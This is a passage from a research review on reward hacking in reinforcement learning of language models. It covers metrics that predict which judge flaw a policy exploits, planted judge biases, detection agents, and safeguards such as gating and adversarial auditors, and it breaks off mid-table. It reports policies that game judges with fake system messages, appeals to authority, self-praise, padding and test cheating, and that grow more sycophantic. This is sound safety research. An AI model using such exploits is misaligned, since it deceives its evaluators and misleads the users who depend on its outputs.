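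The reversal was this large partly because judges working without a rubric were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalize just what the rubrics had encouraged. On HealthBench, whose rubrics put more weight on avoiding errors, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. A better verifier also reduced the loss in overall quality, which with the weak verifier was about twice as large on medical questions and five times as large on science questions.

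The verifiers here applied the rubric's criteria more or less correctly, but those criteria left out much of what makes an answer good. More reasoning would not fix that unless the verifier were free to depart from the rubric. The failure in the Meta and Yale study was different, because the judges there misunderstood what they were reading.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

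Checking every saved version of a policy with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy never sees the rubrics during training. To compute the signal, the researchers put the rubric $C$ into the policy's prompt, have it write ten responses to each question $x$, and compare how probable it finds those responses $y$ with and without the rubric:

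$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. The gap is normally negative, because the policy finds responses written to the rubric less likely when it can't see the rubric. As it learns to do unprompted what the rubrics ask for, the gap moves towards zero. If training instead teaches it to write text that the verifier wrongly credits, its ordinary responses stop becoming more like the ones written to the rubric, and the gap stops closing.

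In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the reward peaked at or near the end of training and so didn't show when the panel's score began to fall. The method depends on the policy writing good responses when it sees the rubric, which it did. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel scored those responses between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary responses never scored above 0.38.

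The practical benefit in these runs was small. Across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping when the reward peaked. The signal could matter more in a run that collapses, but nobody has shown that it would detect an exploit like the Llama policy's. It measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing while judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model.

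### When the reference judge is also a model

A drop in the reference judge's score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, because the policy had no incentive to lower it. A rise is weaker evidence that the policy improved, since it may instead have found a flaw that both judges share.

Checking the reference judge against people beforehand is only a limited safeguard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, which is about how well human experts agree with one another. But the responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against any of these verifiers, so the check is weak evidence of how well the panel judges responses from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to earn credit.

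In the same comparison, the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts no less than the panel did, scoring 80.2 on medical criteria and 80.1 on science. So when the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the credit that GPT-OSS-120B had newly given, some of the mistakes may have been the panel's. The evidence against the weak verifier is firmer, because it agreed less with the experts, scoring 76.3 and 74.5.

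For some tasks, an exact check can serve as the hidden reference. *SeekJudge* (2026) used a program to check agents that operate a computer, and recorded its verdict and the reward model's on every attempt. Over 75 steps, the pass rate rose 25.0 percentage points more according to one reward model than according to the program. With two other reward models, the difference was 4.2 and 2.9 points. Reward models for the same kind of task can therefore differ greatly in how much of their apparent progress is real, and a program can measure this without sharing their flaws.

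Where no such program exists, people can judge instead. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), annotators compared a trained policy's responses with those of the starting model without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the trained policy 50.7% of the time and the starting model 8.7% of the time, and called the rest ties. A majority of four language models preferred the trained policy 63.3% of the time and the starting model 13.3% of the time. The annotators also found a gain, though a smaller one, so progress measured by models can be real. The test was small and its annotators were not experts.

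Human ratings can also show how much a judge overrates its material. *CogEvol* (2026) uses the same judge for the reward and for its benchmark scores, and compares the judge's ratings with human ratings on 128 generated pages of learning material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's average was 0.54 and the human average was 0.25. If the judge overrated every page by the same amount, this would not affect GRPO, but the published scores would still be far too high.

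The number of people a study needs, and the expertise they need, depend on the exploit. Anyone would immediately notice a refusal in place of an essay, so a few dozen readings at intervals during training would have exposed the Llama policy. But a longer medical answer with one more false claim could easily impress a lay reader, and only an expert with time to check each claim would mark it down.

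## Training runs in which the reward model's flaws are known

More data from the same reward model cannot show whether rewards are rising because responses are better or because they exploit the model's errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for verifiers that accept or reject each response. Their verifier accepts every correct response and possibly some incorrect ones. The rewards depend only on which responses it accepts, so the prompts, responses, rewards and parameter updates would be the same whether all the accepted responses were correct or many were wrong.

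Some researchers work on tasks where they can check answers without relying on the reward model. They measure a reward model's existing flaws on problems with known answers, or they start with a reward they trust and plant a flaw in it. Either way, they can see when exploitation starts and which flaw caused it, and test whether a check before training would have predicted the exploitation.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

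Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each response with the correct answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program also checked the answers but did not affect the reward. Many judges accept responses that contain no answer, even when they are given the correct one. The researchers studied 14 kinds of these responses, including lone symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness and fake system messages.

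A policy gets rewarded for a flaw only if it produces a response that triggers the flaw and the judge accepts that response. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of attempts per training step (256 here), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses with the pattern per step at the start of training. To measure it, the researchers sampled 4,000 responses from the starting policy and ran the judge on an example of each pattern for 471 problems.

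The original policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. To get exploitation within 300 steps, Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with examples of the patterns. In the main runs, each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies. Together the patterns made up about a quarter of the examples. Real training data can contain such examples too, though usually fewer. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a tiny share of bad demonstrations in fine-tuning was enough to cause later reward hacking in models that otherwise resisted it.

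One follow-up run used only two patterns, an appeal to authority and an empty explanation that claimed the answer was correct. The starting policy produced the appeal in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The empty explanation appeared in only 0.59% of responses, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. Their exposures were

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

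The policy exploited the appeal to authority first, at step 60, although the false-positive rate alone would have predicted the empty explanation. In another run, the two patterns were the empty explanation and a fake system message. The policy produced the fake system message more often, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time. The empty explanation had the higher exposure, and the policy exploited it first. In all six runs of this type, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure.

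The 36 main runs used seven judges, and the policy came to exploit its judge in 12 of them. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted responses of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
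| Policy's frequency alone | 2 of 12 |

These runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned policies. The false-positive rate is also more useful than it appears from the table. When a pattern that the policy exploited was compared with one that it did not, the exploited pattern had the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time and the higher exposure 97.4% of the time. Most patterns are easy to rule out because the judge rejects them. Exposure helps mainly in choosing among those the judge accepts.

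Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure, probably because a pattern takes over after it has been rewarded a certain number of times (234 to 804 in these runs). For the appeal to authority, this formula predicted step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153. In all six follow-up runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

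Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. On easy ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread, although no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs either. Exposure leaves out the other attempts in the group, which determine the advantage of an accepted exploit. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score,

$$\hat p\,\frac{\text{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

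where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. The score is negative for a pattern that the judge accepts less often than the average response. It ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time in the runs with the four main judges, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a version that other researchers had trained further as a verifier. The verifier was more accurate on the policy's usual answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone symbol as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one.

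Both of those judges reason before giving a verdict. The most robust judge in the training runs, a half-billion-parameter model trained to grade answers, could output at most 16 tokens. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. The judges differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that reasoning did harm, but reasoning did not guarantee that a judge would reject an empty answer.

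A newer or larger judge is not necessarily safe. With thinking switched off, Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, tested in the same way, never accepted the symbol and accepted no other pattern on more than 1.5% of problems.

### Blocking one known flaw

Researchers can block a flaw they know a policy will exploit, but the policy may then exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern automatically rejected in each, and the policy still exploited its judge in all four. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

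Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In the fourth run, exposure wrongly predicted the fake system message. The judge accepted responses with this pattern 30% of the time, barely above its overall acceptance rate of 26%, so the pattern earned little advantage and did not spread.

A policy can also switch exploits even when nothing blocks the first one. In three of the six follow-up runs, the second seeded pattern replaced the first by step 300. Once most attempts in a group use the same exploit, GRPO no longer favours it, but a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still become more common. Checking the starting policy therefore helps more in predicting the first exploit than the one that will dominate at the end.

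*Gaia2* (2026) describes a more successful repair. During reinforcement learning on search tasks, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which led the language-model judge in the verifier to accept wrong results. The researchers added a general check on the style of the agent's output, and this stopped the exploitation in later experiments.

The two results may differ because Lyu and colleagues blocked one narrow pattern in a policy that had learned 13 others, whereas the *Gaia2* check applied to any output in an odd style. An ordinary policy may also have fewer alternative patterns to switch to. But Lyu and colleagues' experiments suggest that developers should remeasure the exposure of the remaining patterns after each repair.

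### Why the ranking matters more than the score

Measuring exposure requires a list of patterns to test. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, instead measured how far a verifier's scores distort comparisons between responses. The task was to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's tool call. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any previous violations. A program can work through all 124,416 possible cases.

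For each decision, the program lists every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be removed. The true quality of an explanation combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that belong to any such reason, with recall $R$, the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation cites:

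$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Explanations also lose points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, so its quality was 0.55.

The researchers then degraded this exact reward in seven ways. Before training, they used each resulting verifier to score prepared explanations of known quality, including complete, partial and padded ones. They measured selection error, the probability that a verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score. Ties count as half, so choosing at random gives 0.5. They also recorded the average difference between the verifier's score and the true score. An optimistic verifier overrates explanations on average, and a pessimistic one underrates them.

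The policy had 4 billion parameters and trained for 150 steps with each verifier. Its true quality was 0.731 at the start. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average overrating | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
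| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model identifies cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The verifier that ignored unnecessary features produced the clearest reward hacking. In one run, its quality score was 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite more and more features, because citing nearly all of them is sure to include the ones that matter. The explanations became slightly shorter in words, so checking their length would not have revealed the problem.

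The verifier with a missing rule gave scores that were much too low, by 0.31 and 0.38 at the end of its two runs, yet the policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with the exact reward. This is because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group. In this invented example, an exact verifier and two flawed ones score three explanations.

| Explanation | True score | Verifier that is always 0.3 too low | Verifier that overrates padding |
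|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Partly right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The true scores give advantages of 1, 0 and −1, and so do the scores that are all 0.3 too low. The verifier that overrates padding gives 0, −1 and 1. Its average error is smaller (0.2 instead of 0.3), but training with it would make the padded explanation more likely. This is one reason error rates and average scores don't reliably predict a verifier's effect on training.

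A verifier can also fail by giving too many ties. In 137 of the 150 steps, the verifier that checked only the stated decision gave every attempt the same score, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. This left the policy with almost nothing to learn from.

### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic errors are worse than pessimistic ones. They estimate that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy. This estimate adjusts for steps with no training signal, and without the adjustment their first set of runs shows little difference. Verifiers that ignored unnecessary features and verifiers that misread 15% of features made similar selection errors, and the resulting policies were about equally bad.

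A second set of runs, with different training software, supports the conclusion more directly. Compared with exact training, the 15% misreadings lowered true quality by 0.012 and 0.018, while ignoring unnecessary features lowered it by 0.083 and 0.093 and measuring only recall lowered it by 0.122. The damage from optimistic errors is also harder to notice, because the optimistic verifiers' scores were near perfect even as quality fell, whereas misreading features makes scores understate the policy's progress.

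The audit predicted the kind of failure a verifier would cause much better than the amount of damage. The damage from ignoring unnecessary features averaged 0.218 in the first set of runs but was between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm. The policy trained with it reached 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for exact training. The researchers had expected the policy to exploit the judge, because at the start of training the judge rated the policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true quality was 0.731. On the prepared explanations, however, the judge had a low selection error and was slightly pessimistic. Whether a verifier appears optimistic can therefore depend on the text used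 to test it, and in this case selection error better predicted the outcome of training.

This result comes from a single run. The judge only identified the features that an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score. A policy has much more room to influence the verdict when the judge must decide whether an essay is good.

### How soon policies find planted biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a judge of open-ended writing. In their environment, CHERRL, a 27-billion-parameter model grades each response against a rubric. The same model separately checks for one planted feature. The reward is

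$$r = s + 0.5\,b$$

where $s$ is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers can therefore see how much of any increase comes from the planted bias. They planted four biases, one at a time, in favour of particular words, warm closing phrases, a fixed format, and praise by the policy of its own response. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with each bias on general instructions and, in separate runs, on health questions.

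The table gives the step at which exploitation began. The researchers defined this as the point where the bonus noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common in top-scoring responses.

| Planted bias | General instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Warm closing phrases | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Fixed format | Step 301 | Not exploited |
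| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the order in which the policy found the features to how closely each one is associated with good responses. If good responses already tend to contain a feature, ordinary training makes it more common, and the policy also receives the bonus. They measured this association with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a worse one. Over the first 60 steps, the ratios for self-praise, which the policy found last, were 0.53 and 0.57. The ratios for the three cases where exploitation began earliest were between 0.91 and 1.09.

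This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that rare phrases could still spread if they appeared in better-than-average answers. But the evidence from CHERRL comes from only six runs, and the ratio changes with the period measured. Over only the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for the fixed format on general instructions and 0.78 for particular words on health questions, although the policy exploited the words about 200 steps sooner. The 60-step measurement also gives little warning, because the earliest exploitation came at step 68.

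After a policy found a bias, exploitation usually spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, and it also seems to have been harder to write. When asked to include each feature, the policy managed the format in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the format spread.

The self-praise bias took the policies longest to find and did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. A run of 300 steps, like those of Lyu and colleagues, would have ended before this exploit appeared. On Arena-Hard, which tests general instructions, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The policies that fooled their judges in the Meta and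 Yale study also did well on a version of Arena-Hard.

### Detecting exploitation from the training logs

Wang and colleagues used CHERRL to test how well other models could work out when exploitation began. Their detection agent could read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared responses from different stages of training, looked for features that had become more common, and examined the steps around the change. The table summarizes how the better version of this agent and the three general coding agents based on Claude models performed on the six exploited runs.

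| Detector | Runs with exploitation found | Average error in the starting step |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| General coding agents | 6 of 6 | 45 to 70 steps |
| Monitor reading samples from separate steps | 3 of 6 | 72 steps in the runs it found |

Giving the monitor the scores as well did not help it find more cases. The agents' advantage seems to come from comparing early and late responses. An unnecessary closing phrase looks harmless in a single response but suspicious if it appears in almost every response after a certain point.

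These results are consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which concerns a monitor with no information about which responses are correct beyond the rewards. The detection agent also has a language model's general idea of what a good response looks like, which is enough to recognise repeated self-praise but might not be enough to recognise a subtle medical error.

The comparison did not include the two runs without exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent sometimes identified the wrong cause. In the run with warm closing phrases, it correctly placed the start of the exploitation near step 70 but blamed responses padded with comments about themselves. Someone who tried to fix the judge based on that diagnosis might fix the wrong flaw.

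### What a check before training can predict

Each of these checks predicts something different, and the choice between them depends on what developers already know. Exposure requires a list of suspected patterns and access to the starting policy. Selection error requires responses whose true quality is known, but no policy. The odds ratio in CHERRL can be calculated only after some training.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What it predicted well | What remained uncertain |
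|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | How often the policy produces a pattern and the judge accepts it | The first pattern exploited, and roughly when | Later exploits and patterns not on the list |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | How often the verifier ranks a worse response higher, and whether it overrates responses | The kind of failure | The size of the damage |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a feature goes with good responses early in training | Roughly the order in which policies found the biases | Whether the result holds beyond six runs |

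Selection error is the more useful starting point for developers choosing between reward models, because they can measure it without a policy. Once they have chosen a reward model and a policy, they can use exposure to decide which flaws to fix first.

Training does not always amplify false rewards that were found in advance. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied natural gaps in the tests for short programming problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. These counts predicted well which problems would later give false rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect). Yet after 400 steps, models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with the larger set.

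The false rewards did not become more common during training. In these runs, they mostly went to mistakes that the starting model already made, and a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is usually no use on another. A phrase that a judge accepts on every problem is much easier to learn. Developers who find false positives should therefore check whether those errors share a pattern that the policy could use across many prompts.

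A check can also predict what happens after hacking has begun. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) started runs from models in which about a quarter of attempts were already hacks, and a stronger verifier checked some of the accepted attempts. In 33 of 39 runs, a measure calculated at the start correctly predicted whether hacking would be suppressed. The correct predictions included 13 of the 16 that the researchers had registered in advance.

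None of these measures finds a flaw that nobody has thought to test for. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends an automatic search for false positives before training, which tries many variations of a response and compares the results from looser and stricter verifiers. Its experiments cover mathematics, tool calls and code, where a program can detect a wrong answer. For an essay, someone would still have to decide which accepted responses were bad.

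The conditions in these experiments also made the predictions easier to get right. The policies had at most 4 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps. Lyu and colleagues taught their policies the patterns beforehand, and Wang and colleagues attached a fixed bonus to a feature that the policy could already produce. A larger policy in a longer run could develop an exploit that appears in no sample from its starting version, so the exploit's exposure before training would have been zero or close to it.

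Most of the flaws also had little to do with written reasoning. In CHERRL, the bonus depends only on whether a feature is present, so a better rationale for the rubric score would not remove the bonus. Arunkumar and colleagues degraded seven verifiers, six of which were programs. Of the seven judges that Lyu and colleagues trained against, only the two related ones were reasoning models run with thinking switched on. In the Meta and Yale study, the Llama policy gave its judge false premises to reason from. Strategies like that remain untested in training runs where the reward model's flaws are known.

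## Trials of ways to limit the policy's reliance on the reward model

Supervising a reward model's rationales and auditing it before training can reduce its wrong verdicts. Some will remain, so developers also try to limit how much a policy can gain from them. They can let an exact check overrule the reward model, combine it with other rewards, retrain it as the policy changes, give it evidence that the policy can't alter, or have a separate monitor flag suspicious attempts. Most trials of these safeguards used scalar reward models or rewards computed by programs.

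### Gating by an exact check

With a gate, the reward model's score counts only if the attempt passes an exact check. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter policy that writes code, using a method they first called Posterior-GRPO. A scalar reward model grades the reasoning that the policy writes before its program. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

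where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a correctly formatted response, $R_{\text{tests}}$ is 1 for a program that passes all its tests, and $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the reward model's score, from 0 to 1. Simple addition would use the same formula without the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$.

Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two correct programs and six wrong ones. The two correct programs and three of the wrong ones have plain reasoning, which scores 0.2. The other three wrong programs have polished reasoning, which scores 0.9. The table leaves out the format reward, which is the same for all eight.

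| Attempt | Reward with addition | Advantage | Reward with gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right program, plain reasoning | 1.2 | 1.18 | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| Wrong program, polished reasoning | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |

Even with addition, the wrong program earns less than the right one. But it earns more than the group's average, so GRPO makes it more likely. The gate makes GRPO lower that program's probability instead.

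*ReCode* compared the methods over the first 500 steps. Simply adding the reasoning score to the reward drove that score almost to its maximum within 50 steps, while results on new coding problems stagnated. With the gate, the score rose slowly and the results kept improving. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than addition but worse than the strict gate. In the full runs, the policy's average on coding benchmarks rose from 50.4% to 58.5% with the gate, and to 54.9% with the format and test rewards alone. The gated policy also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on one benchmark, so it was probably not padding its reasoning to raise its reasoning score.

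The gate discards anything the reward model could contribute on failed attempts. This is a serious loss for agents because, as TRCA reports, often no attempt in a group succeeds early in training. *Reasoning Arena* does nearly the opposite, using its judge only when an exact check gives every attempt in a group the same mark. That preserves a training signal when every attempt fails, but the judge alone then determines the direction of training.

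A gate also depends on its check, because a wrong program that passes the tests receives the reward model's score on top of the reward for passing. When every attempt in a group passes, the reward model alone determines the advantages. If the tests are sound, though, the worst result is a correct program with reasoning written only to raise the reward model's score.

Where no exact check of the answer exists, a developer can use a cruder one. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools, includes a rule that caps a language-model judge's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. The rule catches answers unconnected to their sources, but an invented claim that reuses a few words from the sources would pass.

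### Combining several rewards

Averaging several reward models protects only against mistakes that they don't share. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared safeguards that included an average of several scalar reward models. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, averaging removed about half of the increase that training caused in sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees) and about a third of the increase in programs that cheated their tests.

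Mixing judges from different developers may not help much. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on grade-school mathematics with a judge that had no access to the correct answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict ensemble of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Using the ensemble as the reward did not solve the problem either.

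Developers also combine rewards that measure different things, such as correctness and brevity. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) shows that this can ruin a policy even if every reward is accurate. For example, a policy might either guess quickly, which always earns the brevity reward, or work through the problem, which earns the correctness reward 60% of the time. If the total is the average of the two rewards, guessing earns 0.5 and working through the problem earns 0.3 on average, so training will favour guessing.

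Their general result covers any rule $f$ that treats the two rewards alike. If $\rho$ is the chance that the harder behaviour succeeds and $\eta$ is the chance that a single response satisfies both rewards, the easier behaviour's lead in expected reward is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$$

The bracketed term is the credit for satisfying one reward instead of neither. The lead is positive unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ is exactly 1. Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of GRPO, the policy then converges on the easier behaviour, even if the harder one is more likely at the start.

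Their defence, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes one reward the anchor and pays the others only when the anchor is satisfied. With correctness $R_P$ as the anchor and one auxiliary reward $R_A$, the total is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

In the experiments, $\lambda$ was 1, so a wrong answer received a reward of 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on new mathematics problems, with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens.

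| Reward | Problems solved in four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Credit only for answers both correct and short | 21.9% | 9 |
| Trusted anchor | 58.1% | 175 |

All three usual ways of combining the rewards for correctness and brevity produced a policy that wrote only a bare guess. Giving brevity a weight of only 10% did not help, because GRPO cancels out the weight in any group with no correct attempt. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short also failed, probably because the policy got no reward for long correct answers it could have learned from. Trust-Anchored Gating cut the length by 44% and kept most of the accuracy, scoring about five percentage points lower than training on correctness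 alone.

Developers may not know which reward to trust. Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the policy on each reward for 300 steps, then choosing the reward that moved its copy least from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence per token. In their main mathematics and programming experiments, the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness reward did, so the method always selected the correctness reward.

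This test requires an extra short training run for each reward. A small change in the policy doesn't prove that the reward is sound, because a reward that gives nearly every attempt the same score, like Arunkumar and colleagues' verifier that checked only the stated decision, would also barely change the policy. Li and colleagues assume that at least one reward has no shortcut, and all the rewards in their experiments came from programs. When several language models grade an essay, there may be no reward sound enough to use as the anchor.

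### Updating the reward model during training

Retraining the reward model on the policy's recent outputs could keep it reliable as the policy changes, provided there is a way to judge which of those outputs are good without using the reward model.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a program that compares mathematical answers. On a test set, 96% of the answers the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers because it could not parse some formats. The researchers therefore used it to find good examples, and used a scalar reward model, which also receives the correct answer, to score the policy's attempts.

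At each step, GRPO first updates the policy. The program then picks a correct response $o^+$ from the new attempts, and a language model rewrites it into a response $o^-$ with a wrong answer. The reward model $r$ trains on the pair by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(o^+) - r(o^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. This raises the correct response's score relative to the wrong one's.

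With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy and a fixed reward model, the reward jumped to nearly its maximum around step 120 and accuracy collapsed. The average over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 54.9% to 38.9% according to the paper, though the five published scores average only 29.2%. With the updated reward model, the average rose to 58.0%. Training on the program's verdicts alone reached 57.5%, so updating the reward model prevented the collapse but added little accuracy over using the program alone.

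The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 89.7% throughout. The policy had exploited a version that was not updated but had almost the same accuracy, so the benefit of updating must have come from how the updated model scored the policy's new outputs, which the test set did not contain.

In *Cooper*, the program keeps the reward model tied to correct answers. Without that link, the policy and reward model can reinforce each other's errors. For example, a policy might learn that confident essays with invented sources score well. If the developers then retrain the reward model on recent essays, using its own verdicts as labels, it will favour invented sources more strongly, the policy will write more of them, and the reward will show no sign of the problem. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often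 end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Developers can break this loop with new labels from people or an exact check, but not with more verdicts from the same reward model.

*CoRe* (2026) applies the idea to video generation, where it repeatedly refits the reward model on the generator's current samples.

The policy may be more likely to drift if the same model also serves as the reward model. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, compare them and repair failed ones, using the same adjustable parameters for all three tasks. After five rounds, it had moved about 34 times as far from its starting behaviour as a model trained only to write programs, even though its KL penalty was stronger. Between the first and sixth rounds, its pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% to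 69.6%, while its score on a separate benchmark fell from 79.9% to 77.4%.

That drop is about four problems out of 164 in a single run. Unit tests supplied the reward throughout, and repairing programs had a much larger weight than comparing them. The experiment therefore shows interference between tasks that share parameters, but it does not test whether a policy can corrupt its own judge.

### Training against an adversary

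Developers can also search for a reward model's flaws before the policy does. Beigi and colleagues train two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model that earns reward for responses that score highly and escape detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is good rather than exploitative. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward

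$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severe the gate is. If $\gamma$ is 1, a response that scores 0.9 but has only a 20% probability of being good earns 0.18. The formula works as intended only for positive rewards, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.

The table compares the safeguards when Llama-3.1-8B is the policy. Test gaming is the share of programs that GPT-4 classified as cheating their tests.

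| Safeguard | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
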